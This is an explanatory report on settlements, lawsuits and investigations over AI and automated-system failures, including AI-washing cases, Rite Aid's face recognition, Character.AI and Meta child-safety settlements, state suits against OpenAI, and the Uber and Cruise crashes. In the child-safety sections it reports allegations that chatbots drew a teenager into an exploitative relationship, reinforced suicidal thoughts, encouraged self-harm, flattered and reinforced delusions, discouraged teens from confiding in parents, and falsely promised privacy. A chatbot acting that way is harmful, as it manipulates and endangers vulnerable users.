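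The SEC settled similar cases in March 2024 with two investment advisers, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, which the AI couldn't do. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and couldn't support the claim. Neither company admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Regulators and lawyers call this kind of exaggeration AI washing.

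### AI that did less than its sellers claimed

Air AI advertised its telephone agent, sometimes called Odin, as having "infinite memory" and "perfect recall". DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) quotes the FTC's allegation that the agent often couldn't place outbound calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address. Customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask.

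A business can use that list to test a phone agent before buying one, but a developer can't tell from it how often each task failed, or whether the speech recognition, the language model or the connection to the phone system was at fault.

The FTC alleged that Air AI took about $19 million from its customers, according to CFO Dive. Its operators must pay $50,000, about a quarter of one percent of that amount, and some individual customers reportedly lost five times the payment. The ban on selling business opportunities is probably a bigger deterrent than the payment.

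In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the AI made up. The attorney general thought the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and paid nothing, but it agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculates them or have an independent auditor check them.

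The hospitals could have doubted the figure without any inside information. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe hallucination. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work. Software could check them faster, but someone would have to show that it hardly ever misses an error.

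The settlement didn't include a corrected rate. A hospital that read it would know to distrust the old number but still wouldn't know how often the summaries were wrong.

### A detector trained on the wrong texts

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool recognised AI-written text only 53.2 percent of the time when the text wasn't academic.

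This complaint gave a cause for the failure. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* reports that Workado took the underlying model from Hugging Face, a public repository, rather than building it. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing, and all their AI-written examples came from ChatGPT. Truth in Advertising quotes the FTC's allegation that Workado never tested the tool on marketing copy and other plain language, which its customers typically submitted.

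Workado never admitted any of this, but it may be the most useful technical lesson in these settlements. Any company that downloads a model and sells it for a new purpose can make the same mistake, and a small test can reveal it. A detector that catches 98 percent of AI-written blog posts would normally miss at most one in a sample of 20, while Workado's would have missed about nine.

The record is less clear on how bad the detector was overall. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called it no better than a coin toss, but the 53.2 percent figure covers only AI-written texts. At that rate, the tool would catch 532 of 1,000 AI-written posts. If it also flagged 532 of 1,000 human-written posts, it would be about as good as a coin toss. If it flagged only five of the human-written posts, a flag would be strong evidence that AI wrote the text. People who might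 be falsely accused of using AI need the figure for human-written posts, but the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) doesn't give it.

That analysis describes a promising term that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about a detector. But the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) contains no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to the missing clause by its title. The FTC's summary of the final order doesn't mention the requirement either.

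The FTC settlement requires Workado to keep its test records. They must show why it chose its measures of accuracy, how it kept training data out of the tests, and why the test data suit the way people use the product. An engineer could use these requirements as a checklist, but the records stay private unless the FTC asks for them and decides to publish something.

The order doesn't require Workado to improve the detector. It does prescribe the wording of an email to customers, which repeats the 98 percent claim, says the FTC found no proof for it, and expresses hope that customers will keep using the tool "as a guide". The email doesn't mention the 53.2 percent figure or the training data, so customers could learn more from the trade press.

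### Face recognition in pharmacies

The fullest account of an AI failure in these cases concerns Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. When the software matched a shopper to a photo on a watchlist of suspected wrongdoers, employees got an alert on their phones. Some matches were wrong, and according to the FTC, employees then followed innocent people around the shop, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

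Over five days, the software sent more than 900 alerts for a single photo, at over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another photo, which staff in the Bronx had uploaded, set off more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99 percent of them in the Los Angeles area. Those alerts were nearly 5 percent of the system's total for the period.

The FTC alleged several causes. Many photos were stills from security cameras or snapshots from employees' phones, and Rite Aid used blurry ones despite its own rules on image quality. The company told security staff to add as many people as possible. It never asked its vendors for accuracy tests, even though one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and it kept no proper record of false matches.

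A large watchlist makes false matches more likely even with good photos. If the software wrongly matches a shopper to a given photo once in a million comparisons, a watchlist of 20,000 photos gives each innocent shopper about a 2 percent chance of setting off an alert. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would get about 20 false alerts daily. Adding more people to the watchlist, as Rite Aid told its staff to do, would increase that number.

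Other users of face recognition can act on this account by setting a minimum image quality, limiting the size of the watchlist, and having the software suspend any photo that matches people in two distant cities on the same day. The last check would have caught the Bronx photo quickly and requires no knowledge of how the software compares faces.

But much of the FTC's list consists of precautions that Rite Aid didn't take, which don't fully explain the false matches. Blurry photos can cause a false match, while poor staff training only makes it more likely that someone will act on one. Rite Aid didn't track the overall error rate, so nobody can say what it was or how much each problem contributed.

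The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the photos and any algorithms it had derived from them. Deleting them protects the people in the photos but destroys material that researchers could have used to measure the error rate.

Rite Aid, then in bankruptcy, paid no fine and said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the face recognition allegations, according to *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023). The FTC also said the company had broken a 2010 order on data security, which would make it a repeat offender.

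### A lender's shortcut

Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025, with Earnest admitting no wrongdoing. The attorney general alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. A careful borrower could therefore score worse because others from the same college had defaulted, and the state said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

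Other lenders can easily apply the point about colleges by looking for variables that describe an applicant's group instead of the applicant, removing them one at a time, and checking whose scores change. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. It doesn't include the number of people Earnest wrongly refused or any results showing how the models perform now.

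### The five questions applied

The table applies the five questions to these cases and to Rytr, an AI writing tool whose settlement the FTC later withdrew. A dash means there was no working AI system to explain.

| Case | Payment | Admission? | What happened? | Why? | How often? | What changed? | Evidence that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (FTC, 2023) | None | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Use of the system | No |
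| Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | $400,000 in total | No | Yes | – | – | Claims only | – |
| Pieces (Texas, 2024) | None | No | Partly | No | No | Claims and disclosures | No |
| Rytr (FTC, 2024) | None | No | Partly | No | No | One feature banned, until the FTC lifted the ban | No |
| Workado (FTC, 2025) | None | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Claims only | No |
| Earnest (Massachusetts, 2025) | $2.5 million | No | Yes | Yes | No | Testing and oversight | No |
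| Air AI (FTC, 2026) | $50,000 of $18 million | No | Partly | No | No | What the company may sell | No |
| Cox and its two partners (FTC, 2026) | $930,000 in total | No | Yes | – | – | Claims only | – |

Five of the eight rows concern false or unsupported claims about AI, though the proportion could differ in a complete list because these are some of the better-known cases. DLA Piper counted twelve FTC cases over false AI claims from the start of 2024 to August 2025, seven of which involved business opportunities or coaching. Those cases may protect people from fraud, but they are unlikely to explain why an AI system failed.

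The cause of the failure is reasonably clear only in the Workado and Earnest settlements. None of the settlements includes public evidence that a repair works, and several didn't require the company to repair anything.

The legal theory behind a case probably explains much of the difference, since a regulator can often prove deception without finding out why a product performs badly. The Rite Aid case also rested on unfairness. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. To argue that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, the FTC had to describe how the system worked and which precautions were missing. Workado is an exception among the deception cases because the training data were evidence that the accuracy claim was false.

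The FTC also writes for consumers. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) observed, while discussing prices, that people don't need to know how an engine works to drive a car. That's true, but another carmaker would want to know why the engine failed.

Disclosure theory predicted that settlement papers would be vague when other victims could still sue. The Rite Aid papers are detailed even though many shoppers might have had claims. But the FTC wrote the account in those papers and Rite Aid disputed it, so the detail didn't come from a company volunteering to explain its own failure.

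### Settlements as a kind of case law

Lawyers get more out of these documents than engineers do. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements work much like a body of court decisions. Almost all the agency's privacy cases had settled, leaving very few rulings, so lawyers read the complaints and orders to work out what the FTC would accept and advised their clients accordingly. Solove and Hartzog also argue that the FTC had moved from holding companies to their own privacy promises towards general standards that applied regardless of those promises.

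In the Cox case, the FTC said that Active Listening would have broken the law even if it had worked, because accepting an app's compulsory terms doesn't count as opting in to a service that listens in people's homes. No judge ruled on that, but a lawyer whose client wants to analyse household conversations would still be unwise to ignore it.

Regulators sometimes intend their settlements to teach the industry. *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) includes this quotation about the Rite Aid settlement: "I want industry to understand that this Order is a baseline."

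In *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz objects to comparing FTC settlements to common law. Courts develop common law by deciding disputes in which each side has a reason to attack the other's argument. A company may settle because accepting an order costs less than a trial, even if the FTC's legal theory is weak. Other companies then have to guess whether the agency would have won.

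A federal appeals court took a position between these views in 2015, in a case about data breaches at the hotel company Wyndham. The court thought the FTC's consent orders did little to clarify what the law required, since the companies had admitted no liability and the orders mostly concerned future conduct. But it thought the complaints could help a company with similar practices see that it might be breaking the law. Engineers should probably read AI settlements the same way, starting with the complaint.

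Contested decisions don't always last either. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out an order the FTC had issued against the software company Intuit after litigating the case before its own tribunal, according to PPC Land. But a court at least hears arguments against an order before overturning it.

### The order that the FTC withdrew

Rytr's writing tool could draft customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed to stop offering services dedicated to writing reviews.

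The commissioners approved the order by three votes to two in December 2024. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the two commissioners then in office voted to set the Rytr order aside. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the original order and was now the FTC's chair. Rytr agreed to the withdrawal but had not petitioned for it, and Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that the FTC rarely reopens an order without a petition.

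The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint didn't describe a violation of the law. It identifies three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- the supplier provides deceptive marketing material;
- the product is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

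According to the FTC, the complaint didn't fit any of them. It didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing material, and it acknowledged that people could legitimately use the tool to write a first draft of a review. It described users who generated suspiciously large numbers of reviews, but didn't allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use or even that anyone had published the reviews.

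The FTC concluded that the unfairness claim failed for similar reasons. The complaint hadn't shown that substantial harm was likely, and it asserted without evidence that the service had almost no legitimate use. Because the order corrected no violation, the FTC concluded that it burdened innovation without benefiting consumers.

In *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, called the decision "a green light for scammers." He thinks it signals to the public that mass-produced fake reviews are acceptable as long as a technology company's AI produces them.

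That description of the law goes too far. The FTC still prohibits fake reviews and sent companies a letter about its rule on them, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). It has also kept its theory about giving others the means to deceive. In 2026 it used that theory against Cox's two partners, one of which had ghost-written answers for Cox to give sceptical customers, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000* (2026). But the Rytr decision makes it harder to pursue the maker of a tool when there is little evidence of harm.

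The FTC's best point is that the complaint didn't identify a single published fake review. The agency's weakest is a comparison from Ferguson's dissent. He argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers, but a pencil can't write a thousand detailed reviews of products its owner has never tried.

Investigators might easily have found out whether anyone had posted the generated reviews by searching for them on shopping sites. Because Rytr settled, the FTC never had to prove its case, and the public never learned whether people had used the tool to fill websites with fake reviews or had left most of the drafts unposted.

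### What survives a withdrawal

Rytr's order lasted about a year. By 2026 the legal lesson of the settlement had almost reversed, although nobody had discovered anything new about the product. In early 2025 a lawyer might have told a client with a similar feature to remove it. By 2026 the sensible advice would have been to keep it and watch for signs that customers were posting fake reviews.

The FTC's withdrawal of the order affected the technical allegation less. In its original complaint, the agency alleged that the tool added specific details to reviews that were unrelated to what the user had typed. When it withdrew the order, it said that the facts in the complaint didn't amount to a violation, which doesn't mean they were false. Developers can still test for the fault by entering a few words about a product and checking the output for made-up details. Workado's mistake with its training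 data would also be just as instructive if the FTC cancelled that order.

Promises of future information are much more fragile. If Rytr had agreed to publish safety tests every year for 20 years, withdrawing the settlement after one year would have ended the series near its start. A change of government therefore most threatens evidence about whether a repair keeps working, which none of these settlements has provided so far.

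The Rytr decision may also affect which cases the FTC brings. When Mufarrige described the agency's approach to AI in March 2026, he cited the cases against Air AI, Workado and the cash-advance company Cleo AI as examples of good enforcement. All three concerned deception. If the FTC becomes more reluctant to allege that an AI product is unfair, it may bring fewer cases like the one against Rite Aid, in which the FTC's complaint explained far more about the system than most do. The reasoning in Rytr wouldn't necessarily have ruled that case out, though, because the FTC described actual customers whom Rite Aid's staff had wrongly accused.

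The FTC can also collect information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It has ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The study's value will depend on how much of the companies' answers the FTC publishes, not on whether a later commission agrees with a complaint.

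## Settlements over harm to children: Character.AI and Meta

Families were already suing Character.AI when the FTC sent out its questions about companion chatbots. Megan Garcia had filed the first case in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). In another case, Nolan reports, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

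### What the lawsuits made public

The complaints gave other developers more information than anything that came later. They described particular conversations, so an engineer at another company could simulate a similar one, in which a teenager mentions suicide deep into a romantic role-play, and check whether the chatbot stops role-playing and directs the teenager to help.

But a complaint is one side's account of the worst conversations. It can't show how common they were, and the families' lawyers had to infer the cause from outside the company. Garcia blamed an emotionally manipulative chatbot that seemed too human. That could mean the company had trained its model to keep people talking, instructed it to stay in character whatever the user said, or had no filter to detect users in danger, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

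In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, but the judge declined to hold at that stage that their output was speech. To win on a design defect, Garcia's experts would have had to explain what was wrong with the design, and the company's experts would have tried to refute them.

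In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases in four states, on the undisclosed terms described at the start. At least three questions then went unanswered in court:

- How often did the chatbots respond badly to teenagers who talked about suicide?
- Did the company train later models on Setzer's chats? Jones says this is still open.
- Why had Google refused to release an earlier chatbot? According to the families' lawyers, Character.AI's two founders built it while they worked at Google, and left after the refusal.

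The last answer might have been the most useful to other developers. If Google held the chatbot back because of safety tests, we could learn from the results what a careful company could have known by 2021. We would learn much less from the refusal if Google had another reason, such as embarrassment over silly answers.

Daughety and Reinganum's models of paying for secrecy predict this kind of silence when many other users could still sue. The families may also have wanted privacy for their own reasons, and they had no duty to educate the industry.

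Character.AI made its largest known product change before it settled. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters, and it began sorting users by age. The families' lawyers worried about how the company would carry this out, and about how suddenly losing a chatbot would affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on it.

The ban may well have protected many children by removing them from the product, but any fault left in the chatbot could still harm an adult. A rival that wants to keep its teenage users can't learn from the ban how to make their conversations safe.

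### A safeguard that a buyer could undo

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, the same month the court finally dismissed Garcia's case. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. It asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

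Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they had serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices. Several states had been investigating it since Garcia sued and had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The attorneys general objected that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

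So either the January settlement didn't require Character.AI to keep the ban, or it did and 40 attorneys general didn't know.

The states' filing contains a small, usable safety finding from outside testers. The US PIRG Education Fund, an advocacy group, and the Consumer Federation of America tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. The chatbot promised that whatever they shared would stay private, but the company trains its models on users' interactions, according to its own documentation. Any developer whose chatbots play professionals can check for the same false promise in a few minutes.

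*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the company's 48-page form contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions the states wanted on a sale. This is unsurprising, because a bankruptcy sale is supposed to raise money for creditors, and a bidder will usually pay less for a chatbot business that comes with binding restrictions.

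By late November the coalition had grown to 42. It opposed the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The states also asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on them, from the sale. They cited earlier FTC orders that made companies destroy such models, including one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from young children.

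At the auction on 1 December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court has yet to approve either deal and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

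In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer, which meets part of the states' objection. The account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still be transferred if the age checks missed it. The models will be transferred too, and excluding a child's account doesn't remove whatever a model has already learned from the child's chats. The buyer says it is committed to high safety standards, but that commitment is voluntary, like the one before it, unless the court writes it into the sale order.

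The minors' chats are the best evidence of how often the chatbots failed and in what kinds of conversation. Destroying them would protect the children's privacy, but no one could ever find out how often the chatbots failed. The court could avoid this by letting the states' investigators count the failures before anyone deletes the chats.

It is unclear whether the episode deters other companies. Rivals saw a company settle and then fail within a year, but the company didn't blame the lawsuits for its failure. They also saw both founders return to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, as part of a $2.7 billion deal. An executive at another start-up could reasonably conclude that the people who make the early design decisions may have left, well paid, before anyone sues.

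### Meta settles during a trial

Meta's August 2026 settlement concerns social media, not chatbots, but it had much of what the Character.AI settlement lacked, including public terms, a large sum of money and a trial already under way.

A coalition of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August with four of the states, which wanted about $200 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that Meta and nearly every state filed a settlement on 26 August and that the judge signed it the same day.

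The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms. For users under 18, Meta must:

- limit Facebook and Instagram to two hours a day, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits;
- silence notifications at night and during school hours;
- hide the number of likes and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
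- offer a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised;
- answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Meta must also get better at detecting users' ages, remove children under 13, and stop making misleading statements about safety. It has six months to change the products, and its obligations last ten years.

These terms are far more specific than a promise to run a "comprehensive safety programme", and a court can enforce them. A parent can check most of them on a child's phone. The six-hour rule is probably the weakest because it measures only how quickly Meta handles reports, so Meta could comply by rejecting every report within six hours.

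An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information, report regularly, and be free to take concerns to the attorneys general. This seems to be a stronger position than Facebook's assessor had under the 2012 order. But California's summary doesn't mention a duty to publish the auditor's reports, access to data for outside researchers, or an admission of wrongdoing.

### Eighteen billion dollars, or twelve

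News reports put the settlement at up to $18 billion, while the exhibits to the judgment give a maximum of $17.2 billion. Meta pays over ten years. If it paid $17.2 billion in equal yearly amounts, the total would be worth about $13 billion today, discounting later payments by 5 percent a year.

Meta may also owe much less than the maximum. It can withhold about $5.3 billion until Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok each pay about the same amount and adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks. If they do, Meta's limits tighten to one hour a day and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

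Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to join, although their joining would cost Meta $5.3 billion and halve its teenage users' daily time allowance. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Keeping them from moving to TikTok may be worth that much to Meta, or Meta may not expect its rivals to accept.

This is an unusually clear signal for general deterrence. Most settlements leave rivals to guess what a regulator would demand of them, but Google and TikTok now have a figure they can compare with the cost of fighting a similar case. The states have made it fairly plain that they might bring such a case.

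But the same clause encourages rivals to copy three safeguards before anyone knows how well they work. Meta could fix this cheaply by introducing the time limit three months early in 25 randomly chosen states. Outside researchers could compare teenagers' sleep and mood there with those in the other states, and Meta could publish the results whatever they were. TikTok and YouTube would then have evidence to help them decide whether to adopt the limit or try something else.

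### What the trial had revealed

The jury trial lasted just over a week. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, began to testify the evening before the settlement and defended Meta's record on child safety, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Because of the settlement, Meta did not have to answer the rest of the states' questions in that trial.

The most informative evidence had come out earlier, in a November 2025 court filing in related lawsuits by school districts. It described Project Mercury, an internal Meta study from 2020. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the research. Meta said it did so because the study's method was flawed. That may be true, since people who know they have given something up may expect to feel better. But the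 filing gave other companies an experiment they could repeat with a better method, which a list of product changes would not.

That evidence came out through discovery, which let the plaintiffs demand Meta's internal documents. The settlement doesn't stop discovery everywhere, since thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The public may therefore have lost less information when Meta settled than when Character.AI did, although Character.AI's case was much closer to the problems that AI developers face.

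| Question | Character.AI, January 2026 | Meta, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Alleged in the complaints; the settlement added nothing | Alleged in detail, with some testimony at trial |
| Why? | Competing possibilities, none tested in court | Partly: the states named the features they blamed |
| How often? | No | No figure in the announced terms |
| What changed? | Open-ended chats closed to minors, by the company's own choice | Yes, in detail and by court order |
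| What shows that it works? | Nothing public | An auditor will report to the states, with no announced duty to publish |

Meta does much better on the fourth question, the one a regulator can settle by negotiation. The third and fifth questions require measurement.

### Could OpenAI have learned from either?

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict work on self-improving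 models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values, which has little to do with harm to children.

These allegations resemble Garcia's, and OpenAI had almost two years to read her complaint. From that complaint alone, any chatbot company could have learned to test long, emotional conversations with vulnerable users. The only further lesson from the January settlement was that a company in this position would rather pay than go to trial. Meta's terms came seven weeks before the states sued, too late to affect most of the conduct at issue.

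OpenAI published one technical fact of the kind a settlement could have supplied. In August 2025, as the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, were suing it over his death, it acknowledged on its blog that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It gave no error rates, but a rival could act on the disclosure at once by testing its own safeguards as carefully late in a long conversation as at the start. The disclosure is also some evidence against the theory that companies with lawsuits pending will keep quiet, though OpenAI was under so much public pressure that it had reasons to look candid.

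Meta's time limits wouldn't transfer easily to ChatGPT. OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), but an average can hide heavy use. If 99 teenagers in 100 used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and the last one used it for five hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A two-hour limit would affect only that last teenager, who may be the one most in need of help, and it wouldn't prevent a dangerous answer in the first ten minutes.

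OpenAI has replied to the states that it already has strong protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". As a defendant, it has an obvious interest in asking for industry-wide policies, because a new law takes years and OpenAI could lobby over its contents. The states can also fairly answer that OpenAI doesn't need a law to fix ChatGPT.

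Still, OpenAI has a point, especially about disclosure. In the earlier example, publishing an account cost a company $3 million and saved each of nine rivals $500,000. Suppose each of the ten companies had a different failure to explain, and a law required them all to publish accounts. Each would lose $3 million by publishing its own account and save $4.5 million by reading the other nine. A settlement that required disclosure from OpenAI alone would impose the cost on OpenAI and give the benefit to its competitors, so its lawyers would probably resist such a term.

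## Two driverless-car crashes: settlement and accident investigation compared

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family less than two weeks later, and neither side published the terms. To learn why the car hadn't braked, the public had to wait for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

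### Uber's software in the last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) came out 20 months after the crash. It lists how the software classified the pedestrian at each moment and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
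| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected her about five and a half seconds before impact, which was plenty of time for the car to stop. Under the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 135 feet to stop, and at that speed it covers 135 feet in about two seconds. The software therefore had about three and a half seconds to work out that she was walking into the car's path before it had to start braking.

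The software failed because it discarded the record of the woman's earlier positions every time it changed her classification. After each change, it had little more than the equivalent of a single photograph, which can't show how fast a person is walking. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

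The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent a collision with the braking that Uber allowed. It then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber's design also ruled out hard braking if it would only make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the woman at 39 mph.

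The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said their radars were likely to interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system on. The car missed the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

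### Uber's safety culture

The operator could probably have prevented the crash, but her phone was streaming a television show and she looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. Arizona prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The NTSB also examined why so much depended on one person's attention. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber could check videos of its operators but seldom did, although the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but its software made no allowance for jaywalking.

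Uber made many changes before the NTSB finished its investigation. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, accounted for jaywalking, and braked without the one-second delay. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car again carried two people. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

Uber then reran the crash in a simulation. The new software recognised the woman from about 290 feet away and braked in time. This is more evidence of a repair than any of the AI settlements provided, but it is still fairly weak, because Uber tested the software on the one crash it had been studying for months. The pharmacy chain in the invented example went further by also trying 2,000 new questions from outsiders.

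The NTSB made six recommendations, only one of them to Uber, which it told to finish setting up its safety management system. In two others, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads and to evaluate those assessments. In two more, it asked Arizona to require applications for such tests and have experts review them. In the last, it asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to require and review applications too. A settlement between Uber and the family could not have addressed NHTSA, Arizona or the association.

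### What Cruise told officials

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. A fraction of a second later it started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) names five agencies that were investigating Cruise the following January. The NTSB isn't among them. Three of the investigations ended in these settlements:

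| Settlement | Date | Payment | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Allegedly incomplete information and misleading public comments |
| NHTSA consent order | 26 September 2024 | $1.5 million | Two crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| DPA | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record given to NHTSA, which Cruise admitted |

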